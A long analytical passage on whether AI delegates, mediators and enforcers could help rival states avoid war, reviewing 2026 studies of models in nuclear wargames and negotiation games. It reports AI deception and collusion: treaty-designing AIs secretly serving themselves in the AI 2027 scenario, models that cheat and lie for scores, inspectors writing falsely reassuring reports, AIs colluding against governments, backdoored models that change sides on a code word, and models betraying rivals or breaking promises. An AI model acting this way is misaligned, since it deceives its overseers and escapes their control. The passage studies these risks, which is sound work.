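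*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes tools that might arrive much sooner. Each side would tell its own AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates would negotiate through a neutral AI mediator that could hear secrets without passing them on. Similar systems could settle disputes, or check compliance with a deal by examining evidence too sensitive to show the other side. Forethought lists avoiding wars among the possible benefits.

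A good mediator could prevent the war over a secret cyberweapon in the earlier example. There, B offered A 0.4 of the prize and accepted a 20% chance of war, because it couldn't tell whether A had the weapon. Suppose a mediator could inspect A's systems and tell B only how likely A was to win. B could then offer slightly more than 0.7 if the weapon existed and slightly more than 0.4 if it didn't. A would accept either offer, so there would be no war, and B's average payoff would rise from 0.5 to about 0.54.

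This works only if the mediator can inspect the weapon. If it had to take A's word, A would always claim to have one. Forethought acknowledges that, under known impossibility theorems, the parties will sometimes gain by misleading a mediator. A would also have to show its most secret weapon to a machine, and B would learn enough from the mediator's answer to start looking for a defence.

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, is hopeful about bargaining within countries. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were easy. AI agents could make it very easy. For example, a delivery truck's agent might pay a street's residents for its fumes, or choose another route if the price was too high.

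If the truck's owner refused to pay, a court would have to step in, and Krier treats this role of the state as indispensable. He also accepts that no outside enforcer can hold a sovereign to its contracts. He mentions disputes between states only as something agents might help with "perhaps one day". Easier bargaining would help states find deals, but they could still break the deals they made.

### An AI that holds the weapons

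The strongest version of the argument addresses enforcement. *freeing thucydides* (2026), a post that credits its central idea to AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, predicts that competition between states for control of the future will end in one of two ways. One state may grow so quickly with AI that it dominates the rest. If none does and the outcome stays uncertain, all would gain by having their AIs negotiate a settlement. They would give up their military power in return for a guaranteed share of what they were competing for, and an AI would hold the weapons and enforce the terms.

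Both routes end with a single authority in control of all military force. An AI in that position would not die and would have no outside rivals, so it could stay in control indefinitely.

The post compares this to contracts within a country, which people sign because they know the state will punish anyone who breaks them. Separate states have occasionally created a shared authority to enforce their agreements, as when the American states formed a federal government or European countries gave the European Union some of their powers. These precedents are only mildly encouraging. The American states had recently fought a war on the same side, and within a lifetime it took a civil war to hold their union together. EU members have kept their own armies.

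The proposal requires that the AIs be able to construct such a deal and that humans trust them. The post discusses several ways the first condition could fail. A government might forbid its AIs to bargain, but this would matter only if the country had somehow bound itself never to make a deal, since its leaders could otherwise negotiate themselves or use other AIs. Even if the two sides' goals were completely opposed, both would prefer a lottery with suitable odds to a destructive fight. The exception would be a party that valued its enemy's losses for their own sake. The post considers this case contrived, though governments bent on revenge have sometimes come close to it.

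A more serious problem is that each side needs to know what the enforcer will do. The post suggests that AIs could use methods human diplomats lack. They could train a successor together, so that neither side had to hand its weapons to the other's existing AI. They could inspect each other's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. They could also hold the successor's weights in joint custody, which should stop either side from secretly altering them later.

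None of these methods is secure by itself. One side could subtly sabotage the joint training, and joint custody would then preserve the sabotage. Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave in every situation. The post acknowledges these problems but argues that people have made workable treaties without being able to inspect each other's minds, and that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative.

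It makes the same argument about trust. By the time such a deal is possible, AI will already be running much of the economy and the armed forces. The systems that explain the deal to a leader will be ones the leader already relies on.

How sure a government must be that the enforcer is honest depends on its alternative to signing. Suppose an honest settlement is worth 60 to it, a rigged one is worth nothing, and fighting now is worth 50. It should sign only if it is at least 83% sure that the enforcer is honest. If its only alternative is to fall hopelessly behind, and that is worth 20, being 33% sure is enough. The post is right that desperate governments would accept an imperfect enforcer, but by the same reasoning they might hand their weapons to a machine they think is probably rigged.

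An AI enforcer would also have to deal with weapons it doesn't hold. A state that had surrendered its missiles could build new ones in secret, so the AI would need to watch factories and laboratories everywhere and have some way to act on what it found. Governments may find it harder to agree to that surveillance than to give up weapons they already have.

### Two other designs

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes a fictional enforcer of this kind. American and Chinese AIs design a new system called Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. It keeps to that duty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. This solves the problem Dai noticed, because neither government can take back its promise by reprogramming the enforcer.

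In the darker of the scenario's two endings, however, both AIs that design the treaty secretly pursue their own goals. Consensus-1 serves the AIs that built it, and human leaders welcome the peace because they can't tell that the treaty is a sham.

*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more modest proposal, in which each state would keep its own weapons and AI agents. The agents would follow their government's instructions but refuse any that would break a particular treaty.

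The paper is partly a response to a problem that AI agents themselves would create. An agent loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without being told to, because it thought this would help. Other countries couldn't distinguish this from a deliberate violation, so a government that intended to keep its word would struggle to prove it.

Such agents would also lack some of the restraints on human officials. They would have no conscience or fear of prosecution, and they would be less likely to leak to the press. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

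If states could build obedience to a treaty into their AI agents, inspectors might need to see less of what the agents did. That would ease a familiar problem in arms control, where inspections that build confidence can also expose military secrets. A state leading in AI could also use treaty-following agents to make its promise to share the benefits of AI almost irrevocable.

But a government's rivals would need to know that the agents they had inspected were the ones it was using. The government could run an unrestricted copy in secret, or give the forbidden job to human soldiers. Someone would also have to decide what the treaty meant in doubtful cases. The paper suggests that agents could apply the usual international rules for interpreting treaties, or that the parties could create a special body to settle disputes. Such a body would return some of the hardest decisions to people.

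### Whether the help will come in time

Much of this help could arrive too late. Shulman told Wiblin that rivals should find it fairly easy to agree on trustworthy advisers once AI is a mature technology, because each could train its own from textbook knowledge. The hard cases come earlier, when one country is well ahead and the other can't properly evaluate the leader's systems. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet. *freeing thucydides* concedes that making deals, verifying them and building trust could all be slow, and that one state might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime.

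A reader of the post sharpened this objection by arguing that, as the stakes rise, governments may find the possibility of losing intolerable and go to war before any deal is ready. The reader said that anyone making the argument has to show that AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger. The post's only reply is that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate. That is true, but it doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

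There are better reasons to hope that AI will help states coordinate in time. The post suggests that the AIs may not need to be superhuman, since a billion "saintly" systems of human ability might be enough. States could also begin with small agreements and add to them. If Barnett is right that the ability to coordinate will grow gradually, useful tools for mediation and monitoring should appear long before AIs can merge.

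Shulman adds that good forecasting depends largely on general abilities that companies are already trying to build. AI advice should therefore improve at roughly the same time as AI weapons. Trust is less likely to keep up, because it depends on testing, institutions and a record of good advice, which more computing power doesn't automatically produce. A government could have an excellent AI negotiator for years before trusting it enough to use it.

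People could also gain time by pausing AI development. In the same interview, Shulman said that a pause would do the most good when AI was close to automating its own development. An extra year at that point might allow rivals to test each other's systems. But governments would have to agree to the pause before they had the AI help it was meant to make possible.

### Whether rivals can trust each other's systems

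Shulman doubts that a government could currently be sure that a rival's AI had no back doors. Russia and China can search Microsoft Windows for American back doors, but they can't be certain of finding every one. An AI's back door could come from its training as well as its code. The AI might behave normally for years and then change sides when it received a particular code word.

Wiblin suggested that one country could give the other its training data, so that the other could repeat the training and check that it produced the same model. Shulman thought this was too optimistic, because programmers have slipped deliberate flaws into open-source software that anyone can read. The leading country may also refuse to share its model, since the model gives it much of its bargaining power.

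His partial solution relies on arguments often being easier to check than to find. The weaker country's AI could cross-examine the stronger country's under strict rules that make lies hard to sustain. He mentions work by researchers at Redwood Research, who had GPT-4 write programs with hidden back doors and tested ways of getting correct programs without letting any back doors through. They made some progress but did not catch every back door.

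Cross-examination seems best suited to questions of fact, such as whether a rival's data centre is running a banned experiment. No answer an AI enforcer gives today can prove how it will behave years later, when it controls the weapons and nobody can overrule it. States that distrust each other's systems might therefore accept AI help with monitoring long before they accept an AI enforcer.

### Loyalty to leaders

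An AI could do exactly what it was told and still serve a leader's interests over the country's. Fearon's explanation of why states prefer deals to war leaves out leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the losses. An AI adviser that is personally loyal to such a leader may help start the war.

Peace between leaders could also be bad for everyone else. *freeing thucydides* warns that if AIs are loyal to political leaders instead of their countries, the leaders of the major powers could agree to take what everyone else owns and make the arrangement permanent. Forethought notes that confidential tools that help states negotiate could also help a small group plan a coup.

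Shulman's answer is that AI soldiers should refuse illegal orders, much as human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people. The AI soldiers would also have to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, since otherwise a leader could remove the refusal. He wants opposing political factions to audit the systems together and to approve the systems' rules by a large majority.

Governments have a selfish reason to develop the necessary checks. The US military would not want a contractor to be able to take over its AI systems with a code word. But a president who wants to be sure the systems don't obey a contractor may be happy for them to obey the president. These checks are therefore most likely to work if legislatures and courts insist on them while armies still depend on people.

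### Incompatible ideas of fairness

Two AIs might be honest, extremely intelligent and loyal to the right people, and still fail to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that this could happen because there are usually many deals that both sides would prefer to war, and reasoning alone doesn't determine which one to choose.

In the earlier example, both countries preferred a deal to war as long as A got between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. Suppose A's AI thinks that anything below 0.65 is unfair, while B's AI thinks that A deserves at most 0.55. If both AIs are committed to rejecting offers they consider unfair, the countries will go to war, even though either division would have been better for both. An AI might make such a commitment to avoid being exploited, or learn it in training by imitating people.

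The paper compares this to differences between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers from Western university students are typically 42–48%, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AIs from separate American and Chinese laboratories could also learn different ideas of an acceptable offer. They could start with different beliefs about when a rival is bluffing, and those beliefs might never converge, even with experience.

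Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, because the choice of a fairness standard also favours one side, so the parties would have to bargain over that too. The lottery in *freeing thucydides* has the same problem because the parties have to agree on the odds, and so does Dai's merger because they have to agree on w.

The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to settle on a standard both can accept, but it sees no guarantee that training will make them so. It would prefer developers to address the problem early, by making their systems compatible or building one system together. It argues that people today are in some ways better placed to do this than more capable successors, because they don't know which standard would favour them and tend to care more about avoiding disaster than about getting the last few percent of the gains.

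This reverses the argument for delegation, because it gives people a reason to settle some questions before they hand over the rest. But human diplomats also have different ideas of fairness, and they often compromise. In the example, war breaks out only because both AIs have made commitments that they can't or won't abandon. A government could reduce the risk considerably by not letting its negotiator make such commitments.

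### A settlement nobody can undo

A successful settlement could also be a mistake. *freeing thucydides* expects small agreements to grow quickly into comprehensive ones, because parties that have found acceptable terms would rather permanently remove their weapons from contention than leave the balance of power open to challenge. The terms would reflect each party's power at the time, and if the powerful had bad aims, the settlement could lock them in. Countries without advanced AI might have little say.

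The post replies that the settlement need not cover everything. Parties that valued an open future could give the AI a monopoly on force but leave culture and politics free to change. Christiano was more cautious still, suggesting to Patel that states might make international agreements about destructive technologies one danger at a time, though he also considered a broader agreement on AI. A treaty that only banned attacks would lock in much less than one that divided up the world's resources.

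States could also give the enforcer a fixed term, so that later generations could change the settlement. But each side would then have a reason to prepare for the end of that term, and a state that expected to be weaker by then might want to act sooner. An AI enforcer is believable partly because nobody can remove it, which is also why a bad settlement would be so dangerous.

### If the systems are not aligned

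Every version of the argument in which people fare well assumes something close to intent alignment. An AI adviser has to be trying to help its government, and an AI enforcer has to be trying to carry out the treaty the governments agreed to. Christiano has never taken this for granted, and in 2021 he told Filan that a failure to align AI was one of the worst threats to humanity's potential. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

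He calls the risk of a takeover high but doesn't think one is likely. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he compared the odds to a coin toss if companies developed AI as fast as they could, but expects the real risk to be much lower because they won't. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He describes all such numbers as subjective opinions.

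Christiano and Wiblin (2026) warn in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. An AI inspector with the same habits might learn to write reassuring reports instead of finding violations.

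Easier coordination would also help misaligned systems. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some safety plans rely on one AI to police another, and that such plans fail if all the AIs want to take over and see a chance to act together. If American and Chinese systems could make firm agreements with each other, they could also agree to act against both governments. A treaty that gave them control of the weapons would make a takeover much easier.

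The danger depends on what governments delegate to AI. People can check an adviser's arguments and ignore its advice, and they can compare a monitoring system's reports with other evidence. They have no such protection against an enforcer that controls the missiles. Delegating enforcement would do the most to solve the commitment problem, but it therefore also requires the most confidence in alignment.

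Christiano now wants AI development to slow down, partly through international coordination, but he also worries that a slowdown would have significant drawbacks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal the system or the methods for building it. A country that slowed down would then have given its rivals time to catch up. Governments would have to solve this problem together before they could trust an AI to do it for them.

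## Experiments that put AI models in charge during simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in a crisis by having language models make a state's decisions in simulated conflicts. A government thinking of handing part of its crisis diplomacy to AI would want to know this. The experiments can show how today's models behave in a particular game, but not how states will behave, because no government currently lets a model decide whether to go to war.

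Two studies from 2024 started this line of work. Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases their arms races led to the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine*, gave a simulated US–China crisis to models and national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Studies from 2026 used newer models and looked more closely at why models escalate and whether their answers are consistent.

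### Nuclear crises between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing their actions from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack. Moves at the nuclear end of the ladder carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that raised them by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. At a 10% risk per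 move, a side that made ten such moves would have a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95%. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. The figure for tactical use may be too high because it includes every move at or above a limited nuclear strike on the ladder, and two of the higher steps are only threats to attack cities. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% only as the rate of nuclear signals and threats.

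These percentages are also shares of games rather than decisions, and an average game involved about 31 decisions. Payne lists 28 moves at or above the level of a nuclear strike, out of roughly 650 in the tournament. That count excludes moves that ended a game, but the great majority of decisions were less extreme. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing a lower step.

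Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to change the models' behavior considerably, especially GPT-5.2's. Nine games had no deadline short of a 40-turn limit. In these, GPT-5.2 never beat another model and crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time. The other twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in all of those it played and won 75% of them. In the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it justified a nuclear strike by writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another, so safety tests should include time pressure.

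But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the players learned that their rival wanted to destroy their regime, and in another they learned that whoever struck first would probably survive. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the higher stakes as much as to the deadline.

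### Why no model made a concession

No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing. This is the result most directly relevant to coordination. Eight of the 30 options were these concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and one was to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire. The mildest move the models made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne counts this as the status quo, though it might well count as a withdrawal if troops had advanced.

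Payne finds the result puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher step on the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and territory decided who won. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Even an all-out nuclear attack could win, because the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched one in the same turn.

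A game like this has no bargaining range, because one side's gain is always the other's loss and ruined cities don't count in the final score. The models made no deals, but none were worth making, so we can infer little about whether they would turn down a good one.

Other results from the tournament are more relevant to delegation. Claude's actions matched its public signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its moves. An AI diplomat that behaved this way would betray a rival in large matters after gaining its trust in small ones. Having the same model on both sides did not guarantee peace either. When Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Each model played itself only once,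 and the scenarios were different.

Payne also tested the theory that shifts in power lead to preventive war. In every game about a rising and a declining power, he found models reasoning that they should act before their opportunity closed. But Claude's reasoning attributes the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to the scenario itself, and a model repeating its instructions isn't independent evidence for the theory.

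### A simple game that invites attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced the problem to a single choice. In each period, two players decide at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. If neither attacks, they play another period, up to a limit of ten, which they don't know. Any attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacks.

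Given this order, attacking is better within a single period whatever the rival does. It turns the second-best outcome into the best if the rival does nothing, and the worst into the second-worst if the rival attacks. Attacking also ends the game, so the attacker never faces retaliation later. The only reason to hold back is the value of more periods of peace.

The prompt ranks the outcomes but doesn't give their values. Suppose they are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and players collect a payoff every period. Ten periods of peace would be worth 30, while attacking a peaceful rival in the first period would be worth 4. If the rival will either attack at once or never attack, a player should hold back if the chance that the rival will never attack is more than about 4%. A player that thinks only about the current period should always attack. Some of the differences between models may therefore come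 from how they interpret the rules.

Chupilkin ran the game 20 times with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) in each of four conditions, for a total of 80 games per condition.

| Condition | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
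| Two players, known to last ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players who can send messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

The rate of war varied widely between models. All but three of GPT-5's 80 games ended in war. Sonnet had no wars in the basic game or the one with messages, but it had them in 30% of three-player games and in every game with a known end.

A third player raises the risk of war partly because there is one more player who might attack. If two identical players, acting independently, produce war 65% of the time, adding a third like them would raise the figure to 79%, which is close to what Chupilkin found. Sonnet's results suggest that this isn't the only reason, because Sonnet never attacked in the two-player games of unknown length.

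When both players know the game ends after the tenth period, backward induction leads to war. In the tenth period there is no future peace to protect, so both should attack. If both will attack then whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Several models wrote out this reasoning before attacking. People often cooperate until close to the end of similar laboratory games, so models that have learned the textbook argument may cooperate less than people who have never heard of it. A treaty with a fixed expiry date could prompt similar reasoning, although states still have to deal with each other after a treaty ends.

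### What the messages did

The fall from 65% to 42.5% seems encouraging for coordination. The messages were not binding, so a player could promise peace and then attack. Some models still used them well. GPT-5, for example, proposed that any player who wanted to end the peace announce this one period ahead, so that neither had to fear a surprise attack. Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces war by letting players signal their intentions and reciprocate.

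The timing of the wars makes that explanation doubtful. Players sent their first messages together with their first moves and couldn't read each other's messages until the second period, but nearly all the wars began in the first. The content of the messages therefore can't explain why first-period wars fell from 51 to 33. Simply knowing that they could communicate seems to have made the models less likely to attack, perhaps because a prompt that mentions messages makes cooperation seem more natural.

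Games that reached the second period almost always stayed peaceful to the end. This was true of 28 of 29 games without messages and 46 of 47 with them, so there was little later violence for messages to prevent.

The benefit was also uneven. Mutual attacks fell from 27 to 7, but attacks by one player on a peaceful rival rose from 25 to 27. GPT-5 Mini accounted for half of the overall reduction in war, while GPT-5's games still ended in war at least 17 times out of 20. Communication may reduce the fear that makes both sides strike first, but it gives little protection against a rival that attacks in order to win. Experiments in which models can sign contracts or use a mediator come closer to testing what would protect against such a rival.

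### Advice on nuclear weapons and arms control

A model that advises a government might behave differently from one that plays its leader. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models as advisers, using 151 multiple-choice scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and whether to stop another state from building them. Jensen and colleagues varied which real country was making the decision and asked eight American and Chinese models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

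In the crisis scenarios, the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Almost all of these responses recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its responses, and Claude never recommended it.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's. As an adviser, it recommended nuclear use less than 0.01% of the time, yet it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in every one of Payne's games that it played with a deadline. A game contains many decisions, but even 20 decisions at the adviser's rate would give less than a 0.2% chance of a nuclear strike. Most of the gap must therefore come from the setting, such as the scoring, the deadline or the rival's escalation.

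The advice was also unstable. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Carl Shulman hopes that rival governments could ask their own models the same question and get the same answer. That seems a long way off when one model often gives different answers to the same prompt, although he was thinking mainly of questions of fact. Consistency wouldn't be enough either, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often.

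The models gave different advice to different countries. On average, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models' advice reflected some of them. For example, in a closer review of a small sample, a quarter of the answers to China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

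The results most relevant to coordination come from the arms-control scenarios, where a model could only recommend cooperating with an agreement or refusing it. The refusal rate ranged from 41% for ERNIE to 72% for GLM, with Gemini at 69%. Restraint in a crisis didn't predict willingness to cooperate. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but recommended refusing 54% of the agreements.

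On average, the models advised the United States to refuse 60% of the time and China 63% of the time. A treaty between them requires both to agree. Both countries would be advised to accept only about 15% of the time if the two answers were independent, and at most 37% of the time however closely the answers coincided.

The study's design makes the models look more hostile to arms control than they probably are. Every arms-control prompt Jensen and colleagues used included a sentence giving an official's opinion, and they had no version without it for comparison. In their example about a ban on nuclear tests, the official warns that the ban might give rivals an advantage. The models also had to answer yes or no, which left no room for negotiation. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and all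 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as diplomats usually do at first. The refusals may largely reflect resistance to signing an agreement as it stands, rather than to arms control itself.

When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. If governments followed that advice, there would be fewer nuclear powers that needed to coordinate.

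### Objectives, roles and wording

Several critics think such studies reveal more about the games than about the models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that escalation comes from the objective a model is given. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models describe moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu, and say they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

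*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes milder simulations. Nuclear use in them was usually limited, and they most often ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

If models escalate because of the objectives they are given, present models aren't warlike by nature. But governments routinely tell their negotiators to settle disputes on favourable terms, and a model that resorts to nuclear weapons when given that instruction would be a dangerous negotiator.

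Role-play is another possible cause. Payne's prompts gave each leader a personality, and described one of them as cunning, dramatic and willing to take risks. Gemini, which Payne nicknamed "The Madman", often explained its moves by citing the value of seeming unpredictable. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, and GPT-5.2 never did. The assigned personalities therefore didn't determine everything the models did, but measuring how much they raised escalation in all three models would require a version with duller leaders.

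Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame models' failure to de-escalate on their training data, which contain much more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. They suggest that strategists should write with AI readers in mind. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. This fits the idea that models pick up attitudes from their training texts.

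Minor changes in wording had a smaller effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the idea of a nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for two other models. The other five showed no significant change.

### Newer models and human players

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) objected that Payne's scenarios were too extreme to tell us about the real world, and questioned whether the companies' top-tier models would have behaved the same way. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models he tested soon, and they have. He noticed that the tested models' styles resembled those of an earlier generation in a tournament of simpler games, which suggests that such traits may persist.

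Comparing his results with Chupilkin's casts doubt on that. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude was the most successful aggressor and OpenAI's model was so passive that it lost to every opponent. In Chupilkin's game, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most belligerent and Anthropic's Sonnet the most peaceful. The studies didn't use identical versions of the models, but a government that chose a supplier based on either study could easily be surprised by how its model behaved.

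None of the three main studies from 2026 had human players or advisers for comparison, so they don't show whether people would do any better. The 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison, but its models are long out of date and its scenario had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues explain that a useful human benchmark would need a wide range of people because experts disagree so much. Without a benchmark, it is hard to tell how much of the escalation in Payne's games came from the models and how much from the rules. League and Dawson point out that wargames push human players towards action too.

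Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models could stand in for people. She argues that even a model that copied human decisions well would miss how strange people are, alone and in groups. Panda and Reddie similarly say that models playing wargames provide data about models, not about the human behaviour behind wars. This is a serious objection to using AI players to predict what Washington or Beijing will do. It matters much less when a government is considering delegating decisions to models, because it then needs to know how the models themselves behave.

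When wargames are used to test AI agents, bad results are more informative than good ones. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames are useful for exposing failures in agents that influence decisions but can't establish that an agent is safe to use. For example, GPT-5.2's 40 quiet turns against itself gave little reason to expect what it did in the games with deadlines.

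## Experiments in which AI models make agreements and keep or break them

Besides showing restraint in a crisis, an AI system that conducted diplomacy for a government would have to find a deal that both sides prefer to no deal, write the terms clearly enough to follow, and keep to them later, when breaking them might be advantageous. The simulated crises did little to test whether models could make and keep such agreements, partly because the rules often left them nothing worth agreeing on. Some newer experiments involve coloured tiles and catering orders rather than missiles, but they come closer to testing what advocates of delegation want AI systems to do.

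### Promises and contracts on a board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game called CT-Bench. Two copies of the same model each have to cross a four-by-four board of red and blue tiles, giving up one chip of the matching colour for every tile they enter. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also gets two green chips for the neutral corners. A player that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. Each player is told to maximise its own score, not to beat the other.

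On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can cross alone. On another 20, neither can cross without the other's chips, and on the remaining 40, only the red player can cross alone. Players can promise to spend their own chips on a partner's later steps, but nothing forces them to keep the promise.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game began. In the first, the players agree which tiles each will cover for the other, and a program moves the chips automatically. A player that doesn't have the chips it owes scores zero for the whole game. The second is the same kind of deal written in plain language, and an AI judge rereads the negotiation at every move to decide whether the deal applies. In the third, a player promises up to 20 of its final points to the other if it reaches the goal.

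The table gives averages for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba.

| What the players could agree | Share of the best possible joint score | Games in which both crossed | Non-binding promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Contract over tiles, run as a program | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Contract over tiles, in plain language | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Contract over final points | 78% | 62% | 30% |

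The programmed contract helped mainly by replacing promises. The models made 38% fewer promises with it, but broke the ones they did make almost as often as they did without it. With no contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and the smaller Qwen model broke 94%. These figures count every failure to pay, including any caused by a shortage of chips, so some of the worst results may reflect incompetence more than bad faith.

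Players did worse with plain-language contracts than with no contract on boards where each needed the other. Both players crossed the board in 46% of those games, compared with 61% when they had only promises and 79% with a programmed contract. Only three of the judge's 1,155 approvals were mistaken, so its errors don't explain the result. The contracts covered about 1.3 tiles per player when each player needed two, and the models then cited the contract as a reason to refuse further trades. A partial treaty could cause the same problem if signing it made diplomats less willing to negotiate over what it left out.

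### When one side is stronger

The 40 unequal boards are the nearest match to a world in which one country leads in AI. A stronger player that walks straight to the goal uses six of its 16 chips and scores 70. Suppose the weaker player needs one red chip to cross a tile on its own route to the goal. If the stronger player covers that tile, it loses 5 points and the weaker player's score rises from 0 to 75. If the weaker player gave 10 points in return, the stronger player would finish with 75 and the weaker with 65, and both would be better off than without a deal.

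No model found a deal that left both players better off on any of these boards when it could only make promises, and even with contracts the models found one on only 6–10% of the boards. The programmed contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A leading state would have little reason to employ a delegate that gave help without getting anything in return, or to sign the treaties it negotiated.

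The stronger player did much better when it knew how badly the other needed help. In contracts over final points, GPT-4.1 secured a net gain of 12.9 points for the stronger side when the players could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they couldn't. AI tools that let rivals see more of each other's situation may therefore help strong states more than weak ones, which would give weak states a reason to resist them.

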